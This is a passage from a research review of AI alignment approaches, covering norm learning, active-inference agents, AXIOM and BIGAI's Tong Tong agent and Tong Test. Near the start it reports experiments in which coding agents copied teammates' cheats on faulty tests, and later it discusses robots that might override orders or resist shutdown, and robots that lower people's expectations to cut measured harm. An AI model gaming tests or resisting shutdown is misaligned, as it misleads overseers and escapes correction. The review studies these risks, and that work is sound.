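| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the effect of an accepted cheat is clear, and it also appeared in the other OpenAI models and two open models.

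By the definition of normative competence, the agents that copied an accepted cheat had identified their community's norms correctly, because their teammates were cheating and nobody sanctioned them. The agents' written reasoning often gave this acceptance as the reason for copying. A better ability to learn norms from behaviour and sanctions would not have prevented the copying, and might have made it worse. To behave well, the agents needed to recognise that the written rule had more authority than the team's practice.

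The cheating that followed a rejection is harder to explain as a response to norms. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents how to cheat, because it included code that had passed a test no program could pass without cheating. These agents copied what worked and gave too little weight to the sanction, much like the newcomers that copied sonnets.

Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early enough. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had. A rule may therefore be hard to restore once it has been broken without consequences.

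Little of what the agents had learned carried over without the original conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

In all 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often such cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

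### Whose norms count

Vaid's agents had to choose between a developer's rule and a team's habits. Agents in wider use will face more competing demands. In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. An agent that only predicted sanctions might comply, because the official may have more power than the supplier to punish the retailer.

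Hadfield and her co-authors draw on Adam Smith's view that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone would blame them. Such a person imagines how an impartial and well-informed observer would judge their conduct. This standard is more demanding than detecting sanctions and adjusting to them, and none of the experiments above tests it.

Alignment researchers often don't say whose values they have in mind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 91% named no particular group whose values AI should follow. The reviewers also classified 53% as treating values as static, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed with one another on that question only about half the time.

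Gabriel argues that the main task is to identify fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection, not to discover which principles are true. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that such principles could come from fair public deliberation and still vary somewhat with local customs.

Local norms would then apply within limits set by a wider community. Hadfield and her co-authors describe this arrangement in American law, where a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. A care robot could likewise learn who sits where from the residents, but refuse to join in if they bullied a newcomer. Written constitutions for robots are one way to state such limits.

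*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles don't determine what to do in particular cases. If a care home requires everyone to eat at six, the principle of respecting autonomy doesn't settle whether the rule is a harmless custom or an unreasonable restriction. Somebody has to judge, and the residents' reactions may be some of the best evidence. Norms alone make a poor top layer, because an agent needs some way to reject bad ones, but it also needs local knowledge to apply its principles.

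Even a good human norm may be wrong for a machine. Lazar uses the term "mimetic fallacy" for the assumption that the same norms apply to an AI agent as to a person in its place. A visitor may tell friends what they noticed in somebody's home, for example, but few people would want a robot with cameras to do the same.

### Norms as prices

An agent may also learn the right norm but give it the wrong role in its decisions. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. Their example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must keep the messages it handles confidential. A person who accepts this norm doesn't count closing the deal as a reason to reveal a message, although a threat to someone's safety might be a good reason. Training by reward can only attach a penalty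 to disclosure, and a large enough gain will outweigh it.

The reward in NormGym shows how this works. Li and colleagues define it as

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\omega$$

where *R*task is the reward for progress on the errand, ω is 1 if the newcomer has just received a sanction and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that λ is 5 and that the newcomer can complete an errand worth 8 only by using a forbidden door. Breaking the norm earns 3 and obeying it earns nothing. Raising λ to 10 would protect the norm only until an errand worth more than 10 came along. This is one reason why Sileno and Zurek's distinction between a condition and a penalty matters in practice.

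The argument is about what the reward encourages, which may differ from what a trained network learns. Baum and colleagues accept that a true constraint might emerge inside the network, but say that nothing in the training objective selects for one. They also exempt training on demonstrations or explanatory documents from the argument, because it attaches no penalty to violations. They recommend making violations impossible for norms that no gain should outweigh, for instance by denying the agent access to a file. This would work for the medicine cabinet but not for tact, which nobody can specify fully in advance.

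Hadfield's theory of human norms also relies on incentives. It assumes that self-interested people comply because others punish violations, which may be enough to keep a community stable. But most people would want an agent to refuse to commit fraud or abuse even when the gain exceeds any likely punishment.

### A target that moves

An agent that takes its norms from the people around it can also change those norms. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system influences the preferences and values that people later judge it by. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually accept agents making more decisions for them.

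Suppose that a household wants its robot to interrupt conversations no more than twice an hour, but it does so ten times. Each month, the household's idea of what is acceptable moves a tenth of the way towards what the robot does. After *t* months, the gap between the two is

$$g_t = 8 \times 0.9^t$$

After a year the gap has shrunk from 8 interruptions to about 2.3. The robot seems much better aligned, but only the household has changed. Normative competence would not solve this problem, because an agent could help change a community's norms and then track them perfectly.

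A change in norms is not in itself a failure. Laws now require drivers to wear seat belts and businesses to serve customers of all races, and few people would want an agent to hold on to the earlier rules. Whether a change is acceptable depends on how it happens. Hadfield and her co-authors hold that, at a minimum, AI agents should not displace people's power to determine the norms, laws and values of their communities. A household uses this power if it discusses the interruptions and decides that it likes them, but not if its members merely give up complaining. Developers could try to tell these cases apart by recording what the household wants before the robot arrives, or by asking similar households that have never had one.

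*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* considers a similar reply and objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) agrees that a fair procedure is not enough, since other sources of misalignment remain even when everyone accepts it. But replacing the problem may still be progress, because people who disagree about what to do can often agree to settle it by a vote. The reply is weaker if AI systems also influence what people consider a fair process. Developers would then have to rely more on records from before the systems arrived, even though some changes since then may have been improvements.

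## Building alignment into a learned model of the world

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa et al., 2024) proposes an agent that learns a general model of other agents as part of its model of the world. The newcomers in the norm-learning experiments had no such model of the people who enforced the rules, and had to learn the rules one at a time. In the paper's roadmap, the agent starts with core knowledge, learns what causes what, infers how other agents see the world and what they prefer, and then acts cautiously on those preferences.

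### Active inference

The roadmap builds on active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. In this theory, an agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden causes and to the observations they produce. The agent perceives by inferring the causes behind its observations, as when a robot hears a crash and a cry and concludes that the blocks have fallen and woken the child. It acts by choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a measure that combines how far the plan is likely to miss the agent's preferences with how unclear its observations are likely to be.

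The agent uses a probability distribution over desired future states instead of a separate reward function, as *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains. A robot that wants the child to stay asleep might give that state a probability of 95%, and it then acts to make the "prediction" come true. Da Costa and colleagues depend heavily on this feature, because if an agent's model of the world contains its preferences, anyone who learns the model also learns the preferences.

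### From core knowledge to a causal model

Structure learning means working out which things exist in a situation and which of them affect which others. The number of possible structures grows quickly. Three variables allow 25 causal diagrams without loops, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many for a robot to check one by one.

Da Costa and colleagues propose to narrow the search with core knowledge, which makes some diagrams much less probable from the start. Their example is the principle that agents can affect one another at a distance but objects can't. They write that if two things seem to interact across a room, a learner could infer with certainty that at least one of them is an agent. But that learner would conclude that either a television or its remote control was an agent. If the principle instead made interaction between distant objects unlikely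 but not impossible, the learner could correct this mistake.

The agent scores the remaining models by how well they explain the data, minus a penalty for complexity. A model in which noise wakes the child therefore scores higher than one with a separate explanation for every bad night. The agent updates its beliefs about the current situation with each observation, but revises its beliefs about causal structure more slowly because they need more data. It also periodically simplifies its model by removing parts that no longer improve the explanation enough to justify their complexity.

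This has some precedent. Da Costa and colleagues cite an earlier agent that learned simplified Atari games about as quickly as people by searching for a program that would explain each game. A later version, which included core knowledge as soft constraints, learned in a more human-like way. But the first agent searched among programs written in the same code as the games, and no one has equivalent code for a real environment such as a household.

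### Risk and ambiguity

Expected free energy has two parts. For an action *a*, possible states *s* and observations *o*, one common form is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,\ln\frac{P(s \mid a)}{P^*(s)}}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,H[P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the states the agent expects, *P*(*s* | *a*), differ from those it prefers, *P**(*s*). Ambiguity is the average entropy *H*, or unpredictability, of the agent's observations given the state. The agent chooses the action with the lowest sum of risk and ambiguity.

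Suppose a robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to the child being asleep and 0.05 to her being awake. It can vacuum her room, vacuum next door or tidy her room by hand. Each plan has some chance of waking her, and some chance that the robot's microphone will correctly register whether she is awake. The robot has no preference about which room it is in.

| Plan | Chance of waking her | Microphone is right | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
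|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum her room | 50% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| Vacuum next door | 10% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Tidy her room by hand | 20% | 99% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

For the last plan, the risk is 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.95) = 0.14, and the ambiguity is −0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.06. The robot tidies by hand because it will be able to hear whether the child has woken, even though this is twice as likely to wake her as vacuuming next door.

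Da Costa and colleagues argue that this objective makes agents cautious. The risk term steers them away from states that their preferences assign a low probability, and the ambiguity term leads them to find out more before they commit, for instance by asking a user what a request means. The example supports this for the noisiest plan, but the formula doesn't guarantee caution in the ordinary sense.

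The risk term penalizes any departure from the agent's preferred distribution, even one that makes the best state more likely. A plan that was certain not to wake the child would have a risk of ln(1 ÷ 0.95) = 0.05, which is worse than the 0.02 for vacuuming next door. To avoid this, the robot's designers would have to put nearly all the preferred probability on sleep. Even then, the penalty for a rare disaster can be small. If the robot gives a serious injury a preferred probability of one in a million, a plan with a 1% chance of causing one has a risk of only 0.08. By comparison, the difference in ambiguity between listening through a wall and listening in the room is about 0.55. For the risk from the injury to equal that difference, the injury's preferred probability would have to be below one in 10²⁶.

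A stranger weakness is that the ambiguity term measures how predictable the observations are in each state, not how much they reveal. A microphone that is switched off always registers silence, so its ambiguity is zero. If the robot could vacuum next door with the microphone off, that plan would score 0.02 and beat all the others. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, defines risk over observations instead of states, and shows that the total then equals minus the sum of the information gained and the expected utility. The plan with the microphone off still wins under this definition, because the robot prefers to hear silence and would hear nothing else. A robot that planned further ahead might keep the microphone on to inform later decisions, and designers could remove the switch, but the caution would then come from the planning horizon or the designers.

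Experiments and theory also give reasons for doubt. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) found that agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, partly because the failing plans had low risk scores. The agents had rarely tried these plans and had only vague expectations about where they led. Another term in the agents' calculations partly offset the effect. In the simulated world of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), reducing ambiguity draws the agent to places with food, because it can best resolve its uncertainty there. This is harmless for a forager, but in other settings the most informative place may also be the most dangerous. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves that agents of this kind learn and perform well under certain conditions, but warns against treating such guarantees as "blanket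 safety assurances".

### Learning what people prefer

To act on other people's preferences, the agent has to infer their generative models from what they do. The easiest way is to assume they are like itself and use its own model for them. This fails if the two models differ in structure, as those of an AI teacher and a child would. The agent then has to learn the other person's model much as it learned its model of the rest of the world. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to a technique in computational psychiatry, where researchers look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. They also expect the agent to ask questions, because what it doesn't know about other people adds to its uncertainty.

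The same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies to this step. To narrow down the combinations, the roadmap relies on the assumption that people minimise expected free energy or some other known objective.

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being at a given time as the log evidence for that person's generative model, and harm as its negative:

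$$\text{well-being}(t) = \ln P(d), \qquad \text{harm}(t) = -\ln P(d)$$

Here *d* is the person's data at the time, including what they perceive. Under this definition, someone is doing well if things are as they should be according to their model.

Under this definition, a robot could reduce harm by lowering a person's expectations. Suppose a woman in a care home expects her daughter to visit on 90% of Sundays. A Sunday without a visit then counts as −ln 0.1 = 2.3 units of harm. After a year of disappointments, she expects a visit on only 10% of Sundays, and a Sunday without one counts as −ln 0.9 = 0.1 units, though she may miss her daughter as much as ever. A robot that persuaded her not to expect anyone would therefore reduce the measured harm. Defenders of the definition could reply that her model contains a lasting preference for visits as well as a forecast, and that only the preference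 should count. The robot would then have to separate the two, and could no longer infer what she wants from what she expects.

The roadmap itself warns that understanding people doesn't make an agent benevolent, and that even a benevolent agent might manipulate people for their own good.

### Asimov's laws as formulas

Da Costa and colleagues use the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories to illustrate how an agent could put its knowledge of others to good use. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must also obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Asimov used the laws to explore how simple rules fail, and Da Costa and colleagues do not offer them as a practical solution.

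Their version of the First Law keeps only one variable in the expected free energy, the harm *h* to the person the robot is meant to protect:

$$G(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(h \mid a,d)\,\|\,P(h \mid d)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o \mid h,d)\big]$$

The first term is the same risk as before, in standard notation, and the second is the ambiguity. *P*(*h* | *d*) is the distribution the robot prefers. Designers could make it fall exponentially, so that each extra unit of harm reduces the preferred probability by a constant factor. The robot would then try to keep harm low and to find out how the person is doing. It would still have the same peculiarity as the robot with the vacuum cleaner, because an exponential distribution gives harm some probability and the robot would try to match that distribution.

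With several people, the robot needs a preference about their combined harm. The roadmap mentions the option of treating everyone equally and independently by multiplying their individual distributions. If these are exponential, harming two people by 3 units each has the same preferred probability, *e*⁻⁶, as harming one by 6 and the other not at all. If the probability instead fell with the square of the harm, the robot would strongly prefer to spread the harm, because the even split would have a probability of *e*⁻¹⁸ and the uneven one *e*⁻³⁶. The choice of distribution therefore affects how fairly the robot shares harm between people, and Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it is a complex ethical question, which they leave open.

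The robot would learn the other two laws. People suffer harm, in the sense defined above, when a robot disobeys them, so the robot would learn that it should usually obey. It would also learn that it can't protect anyone once it is destroyed. But it would follow these lessons only when doing so reduced harm overall. It would override an order if it judged that the person would be better off, and for the same reason it might resist being switched off. Da Costa and colleagues accept that such robots would override some orders, and suggest limiting what they can do until they understand well enough what benefits people.

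Another difficulty is that the robot takes its planning horizon from its model of the person, so it may not protect someone from an event that they can't foresee but would certainly care about when it came. For example, it may not protect a toddler from tooth decay, because she doesn't worry about it. Da Costa and colleagues expect a robot that serves a group to adopt the longest horizon among its members, which would help the toddler if her parents were in the group.

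Beyond the laws, they suggest that a robot might care for all agents in its environment, not only humans. They also point out that alignment doesn't always require a model of others, since gut bacteria mostly live in harmony with their host without any theory of mind. Researchers could look for a "free-energy equilibrium", an arrangement in which each member of a group does as well as it can by its own model given what the others do. However, *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) notes that a group usually has many such equilibria, and that in some a handful of agents control the rest. Somebody therefore has to decide which equilibria are acceptable.

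### What researchers have built

Researchers have made most progress on the first half of the roadmap. *AXIOM* (2025) introduced a game-playing agent of the same name that groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types and breaks their movements into simple pieces, such as falling or bouncing. It also learns how objects affect one another when they come close. When nothing in its model explains an observation, it adds a new component, and it regularly tries to merge components that do the same job. Merging lets it generalise from individual events. After a few missed balls, for example, it can learn that it loses points whenever a ball touches the bottom of the screen.

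AXIOM played ten simple games for 10,000 steps each and was compared with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning quickly. The table gives the average total score in five of the games, including scores for a version of AXIOM without the reward for gaining information.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
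| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six of the ten games and tied for first in two, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. It came last in the other two, Drive and Cross, which seems to contradict the paper's statement that it matched or beat both rivals in every game. The rivals also improved with more practice, so the result is about how quickly AXIOM learns. AXIOM's model is easier to inspect than a neural network, and the team could plot where on the screen it predicted a loss of points.

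Without the bonus for information, the average score was higher in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The team explains that the bonus drew the agent to informative states where it lost points. The bonus rewarded learning how objects interact, so it differs from the ambiguity term above, but both are exploratory drives of the kind the roadmap relies on for safety. In a household robot, such a drive could hurt somebody, for example if it made the robot curious about glass.

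The team built in the core knowledge by hand, which they name as a limitation. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) adds that the agent's assumptions of separate objects, few interactions and simple motion are typical of arcade games. BBF and DreamerV3 also differ from AXIOM in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the core knowledge contributed. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that choose the observations most likely to reveal the structure of their world, and illustrates it with a small puzzle about three balls.

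None of this work tests alignment. AXIOM pursues a score in games that contain no one whose preferences it should respect. Da Costa and colleagues describe their alignment proposals as conceptual because the proposals depend on agents that can represent others with different generative models, and no one has developed such agents yet.

The nearest thing to a test is a small simulation by Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's move and gives the partner's payoff a weight λ, between 0 for complete selfishness and 1 for complete selflessness. If *p* is the predicted chance that the partner will cooperate, the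 advantage of cooperating is

$$5\lambda - p - 1$$

When λ is 0, this is always negative, however well the agent predicts. In the simulations, selfish agents that learned to predict their partners likewise cooperated no more than those that didn't. Pairs with equal concern for each other cooperated in about half the rounds at λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% at λ = 0.5. The roadmap's step from understanding others to acting well towards them therefore requires more than understanding.

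Concern for a partner can also leave an agent open to exploitation. According to the formula, an agent needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner that is sure to cooperate, but only above 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect, because a defector gains more from the agent's cooperation. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating and fell behind by 5 points a round. Better prediction doesn't help such an agent, because it has no way to reduce its concern for a partner that exploits it. The simulation was also much simpler than the roadmap requires, since the agents knew each other's payoffs and the researchers set λ by hand.

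### Would goals take care of themselves?

In an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Roman Leventov made the bolder claim that an agent's generative model matters more than its goals. He argued that in active inference, goals are only predicted states within a plan, and an agent may drop them at any step. In his view, people and AI systems should first agree on method (how to reason), then on science, and then on particular facts. Method is the most important because it helps to produce agreement on the rest. If people and AI systems start from the same beliefs and principles, he argued, they should arrive at the same plans, and goal alignment "will take care of itself".

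Leventov considers it futile to align goals directly without such agreement. Someone who asks an AI system to make people happy relies on a theory of what happiness is, a way to tell who has it and a view on whether animals count. If the system differs from the person on any of these, the instruction can go badly wrong.

A reader replied that two copies of an agent would compete if placed in an environment that can support only one, even though they have the same model of the world and, in a sense, the same goals. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said his post should have taken better account of game theory.

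Agents that agree about the facts can still conflict if their goals refer to themselves. For example, two identical household robots have one battery charge between them, and each wants to keep running. Both know which robot is on the left, how much charge remains and that only one of them can use it. They agree about everything that a third party could describe, but "I keep running" is about a different robot for each of them, so no further fact or better method will end the conflict. It would disappear if both wanted only the floor to be clean, because although they would still have to decide which of them should take the charge, neither would mind if the other got it.

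The objection thus applies to preferences that refer to the agent itself. Such preferences are natural in a theory first developed to explain how living things keep themselves alive. The selfish agents in the simulation by Albarracin and colleagues mostly defected against each other, even though they had the same design and payoffs. Sharing a model makes each member's goal the group's only if the preferences in the model are about the group. This qualifies a hope in the roadmap, which cites simulations suggesting that populations may come to share one model and, with it, the group's goal.

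*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* treats goal alignment and theory of mind as separate features of its agents. Each agent shares some goals with its partner and has some private ones, and a parameter sets how much the private ones count. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want, can make the outcome worse if the partner's behaviour fits several goals.

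Leventov could answer that his account of method includes ethics. Two agents who agree on ethics may agree that the robot with the more urgent task should have the charge. But the argument would then assume agreement on values, so it would be unsurprising that aligned goals followed. If his account leaves ethics out, the two robots are a counterexample.

His claim about what happens without agreement is more convincing. Two robots that both want the child to sleep will still work against each other if only one believes that the vacuum cleaner wakes her, and agreeing on the facts would end the conflict. A sound method of forming beliefs is also more useful than a stock of true beliefs, because an agent can use it to correct its mistakes. This argument has the same limit as the dependency argument, since a burglar may reason as well as the homeowner without sharing the homeowner's goals.

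### Representation before value

Takahashi's theory orders the layers most explicitly. It describes translation between two agents at three levels. State-representation alignment translates what one agent has picked out of a situation into a form the other can use. World-model alignment relates the agents' models of how observations and hidden states are connected. Value alignment relates the outcomes each agent prefers. Takahashi places current training methods based on human feedback mainly at the value level and argues that they often neglect the other two.

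The theory orders values and representation in two ways. Values come first in motivation, because they determine what is worth noticing or protecting. In practice, representation comes first, because one agent can't process another's values until the two have at least partly aligned their representations. Takahashi maintains that the two orders don't conflict, since one concerns what guides the process and the other how it takes place. Aligned representations also help agents align their world models, but those models in turn limit which representations and values the agents can keep aligned, so the practical order isn't strictly one-way.

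Takahashi does define what a translation loses. If *Y* is what the sender wants to estimate, *T* the sender's representation and *T̃* the translated version, the loss is

$$\Delta I = I(T;Y) - I(\tilde{T};Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If a parent's sense of how deeply the child is sleeping carries 0.5 bits of information about whether she will wake, and the robot's version carries 0.3, the translation has lost 0.2 bits. This gives researchers something to measure, but it doesn't establish which layer must come first.

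Takahashi stipulates the order of the hierarchy without proving it, presenting the hierarchy conceptually and leaving its precise mathematical structure to later research. The definitions don't imply the order either, because they describe value alignment as a mapping between preferred distributions over observations, with no mention of the agents' internal representations. Two robots with identical sensors could match their preferred observations directly, even if they encoded the world quite differently. A person and a robot don't share sensors, so they would first need to establish which of the robot's observations correspond to the person's. That is a good reason to expect some alignment of representations to come first in their case, though the theory itself doesn't require it.

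An experiment could test the order by giving agents the same training on values after different amounts of training on representations. The closest existing evidence is mixed. In the bandit experiments of Wynn and Sucholutsky, human-like similarity judgments helped agents learn values, but language models did well without closely matching human judgments of similarity. Some agreement in representation may be necessary, as Takahashi holds, but so easy to reach that a lack of it seldom prevents agents from learning values.

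## Tong Tong, a virtual child tested on abilities and values

Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) have built an agent called Tong Tong on the idea that behaviour should arise from values inside the agent. The active-inference roadmap rests on a related idea, but its agent has not been built. Tong Tong, named after the Chinese word for "general", looks like a small girl, lives in a simulated home and chooses some of its own tasks. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who returned to China in 2020 to found the institute, wants values and an understanding of cause and effect, rather than ever larger datasets, to drive AI. His team has also designed a test that scores agents on abilities and values.

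### The agent and its home

In BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own* (2025), a feature the institute supported in *Science*, Zhu describes agents as having three components. C is the cognitive architecture, which handles reasoning, learning and decisions. U is a set of functions representing how well the agent understands and can act on its surroundings. V is a set of value functions that motivate the agent. U covers social rules as well as physical ones, so it includes knowing that a family objects to noise during a nap, but any motive to keep quiet comes from V.

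Zhu recalls in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that Tong Tong's whole world was once a tabletop with toys to pick up and stack. The team then added a room, a three-bedroom flat, a family (parents, grandparents and a younger brother), a kindergarten and finally a town. Much like the layers, the sequence runs from handling objects to dealing with people. Zhu doesn't report what happens to an agent that skips a stage, so the order remains untested.

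*World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* (South China Morning Post) describes a public demonstration. When programmed to like tidiness, Tong Tong straightened a crooked picture frame, fetching a stool if the frame was too high, and wiped up spilled milk with a towel. *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event* (Yuan, 2024) quotes a BIGAI employee explaining that lowering the agent's "fullness" makes it look for food, and raising its "tidiness" makes it pick up bottles. Neither newspaper gives a success rate, but the examples show that staff change V and the agent finds its own way to act on the change.

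### The Tong Test

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, propose that an artificial general intelligence must have five characteristics:

- Infinite tasks: it can handle tasks that nobody defined in advance.
- Self-driven task generation: it works out what needs doing without detailed instructions.
- Value alignment: its values motivate its tasks and have the same basic dimensions as human values.
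- Causal understanding: it grasps the physical and social laws that determine which actions will work.
- Embodiment: it acts through a physical or virtual body.

Causal understanding connects the values to the behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a monkey wants a banana because it is hungry, cannot jump two metres because of gravity, and so climbs the tree.

To generate tasks, the test platform describes a scene as a graph of objects and their relations, together with "fluents", quantities that change over time, such as how full a cup is. A task is a pair of sets of states, one for the start and one for the target:

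$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi = \{\, s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\; i = 1, \dots, k \,\}$$

Each *f* is a feature of the state *s*, such as the distance between two objects, and *t* is the value it must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the target set contains every state in which the cup is full, wherever the chairs are. The platform can produce new tasks indefinitely by sampling new combinations of objects, states and actions, although Peng and colleagues accept that testers can only run a finite number.

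The test has five dimensions of ability (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and one of value, each with five levels. Higher levels of ability require the agent to represent more of the world, as a growing child does. The levels of value rise from physiological and survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Cleaning a table, for example, might require vision at level 2, motor skills and reasoning at level 3, and values at level 2. The agent's level in each dimension is the level of the hardest task it completes, so the result is six numbers.

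This scoring rule assumes an agent that passes a hard task could also pass the easier ones, so it would miss gaps like o1's weakness on hidden objects.

### From a cup to its owner

To test whether an agent values safety, Peng and colleagues suggest placing a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table and watching whether the agent moves it without being told to. The agent needs enough physical understanding to see the cup, foresee that someone could knock it off and find a stable place for it. It also needs a value, because physical understanding alone gives it no reason to prefer a whole cup to a broken one.

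The task becomes social once the cup has an owner. Peng and colleagues define social states as agents' estimates of physical ones, such as where someone believes an object is. Suppose a grandfather leaves his coffee near the edge and goes to answer the door. If the agent takes it to the kitchen, the coffee is safe, but his belief about where it is becomes false. The target could therefore require that the cup be at least 20 centimetres from any edge and that the grandfather know where it is. Moving the cup to the middle of the same table would probably meet both conditions. Whether the agent should touch his coffee at all depends on the household's customs, which it would have to learn from the people there.

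An agent that leaves the cup alone may lack the value, or it may have failed to see the cup or foresee the fall. Testers could distinguish these cases by asking it to move the cup. If it moves the cup only when asked, it has the ability. Moving the cup unprompted is also ambiguous, since an agent that only likes tidy tables might do the same. A neat row of glasses along the edge would be a better test, because the glasses are already tidy but could still fall.

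### The current test and its results

BIGAI's *General Testing* describes the current version, which keeps the six dimensions and relates an agent's results to stages of childhood, such as ages 3 to 4 and 5 to 6. One part uses eight household tasks to test whether abilities carry over to new tasks and settings. Another examines the tasks an agent sets itself. The value test uses BIGAI's own dataset to assess an agent's value orientation, how well it regulates its values and whether they remain stable under perturbation. A stable agent would presumably still move the cup to safety after someone rearranged the furniture or told it that cups belong at the edge.

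The published scores all concern abilities. In late November 2026, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* ranked five models from other organisations on the eight tasks but gave no scores for Tong Tong. He Liang (2026), in *World's First General Intelligent Agent "Tong Tong" 3.0 Debuts*, reports that the version released on 29 March 2026 has a mind equivalent to that of a child aged 5 to 6, but gives no supporting test results.

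The ranking comes from *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models in September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 24.5 out of 100. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence in Family Environment* (2026) also gives scores, for children of unstated age and for two unnamed models. BIGAI helped to draft this local standard, which took effect on 1 September 2026. In the table, the last column comes from the 2025 study and the others from the standard.

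| Task (scores out of 100) | Children | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase | 52 | 55 | 5 | 12 |
| Understanding buttons | 74 | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| Tidying or setting a table | 69 | 30 | 13 | 27 |
| Choosing a gift | 57 | 29 | 34 | 68 |
| Counting objects | 70 | 33 | 27 | 48 |
| Building with blocks | 74 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| Tidying a room | 50 | 24 | 15 | 23 |
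| Jigsaw puzzle | 88 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Average | 67 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

The standard combines the scores for different tasks into a measure of generalisation:

$$T = \mu - \lambda\sigma$$

Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation across tasks, and λ sets the penalty for uneven performance. With λ = 1 and scores expressed as fractions, model 1 gets 0.299 − 0.127 = 0.172 and model 2 gets 0.108. By the same formula, the children would get about 0.55.

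The comparison with children is less direct than it appears in the table. For *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) asked parents of children aged three to six to rate 124 behaviours from −2 ("cannot do it at all") to 2 ("can do it fully"), and obtained 333 usable questionnaires. They then tested four models on the eight tasks, and the models scored significantly lower than six-year-olds on nearly every one. However, the researchers marked the models' attempts by hand, while they relied mainly on parents' judgment to assess the children. Parents may overestimate their children, and a child who can pack a real suitcase might struggle to do it through a computer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend observing children directly.

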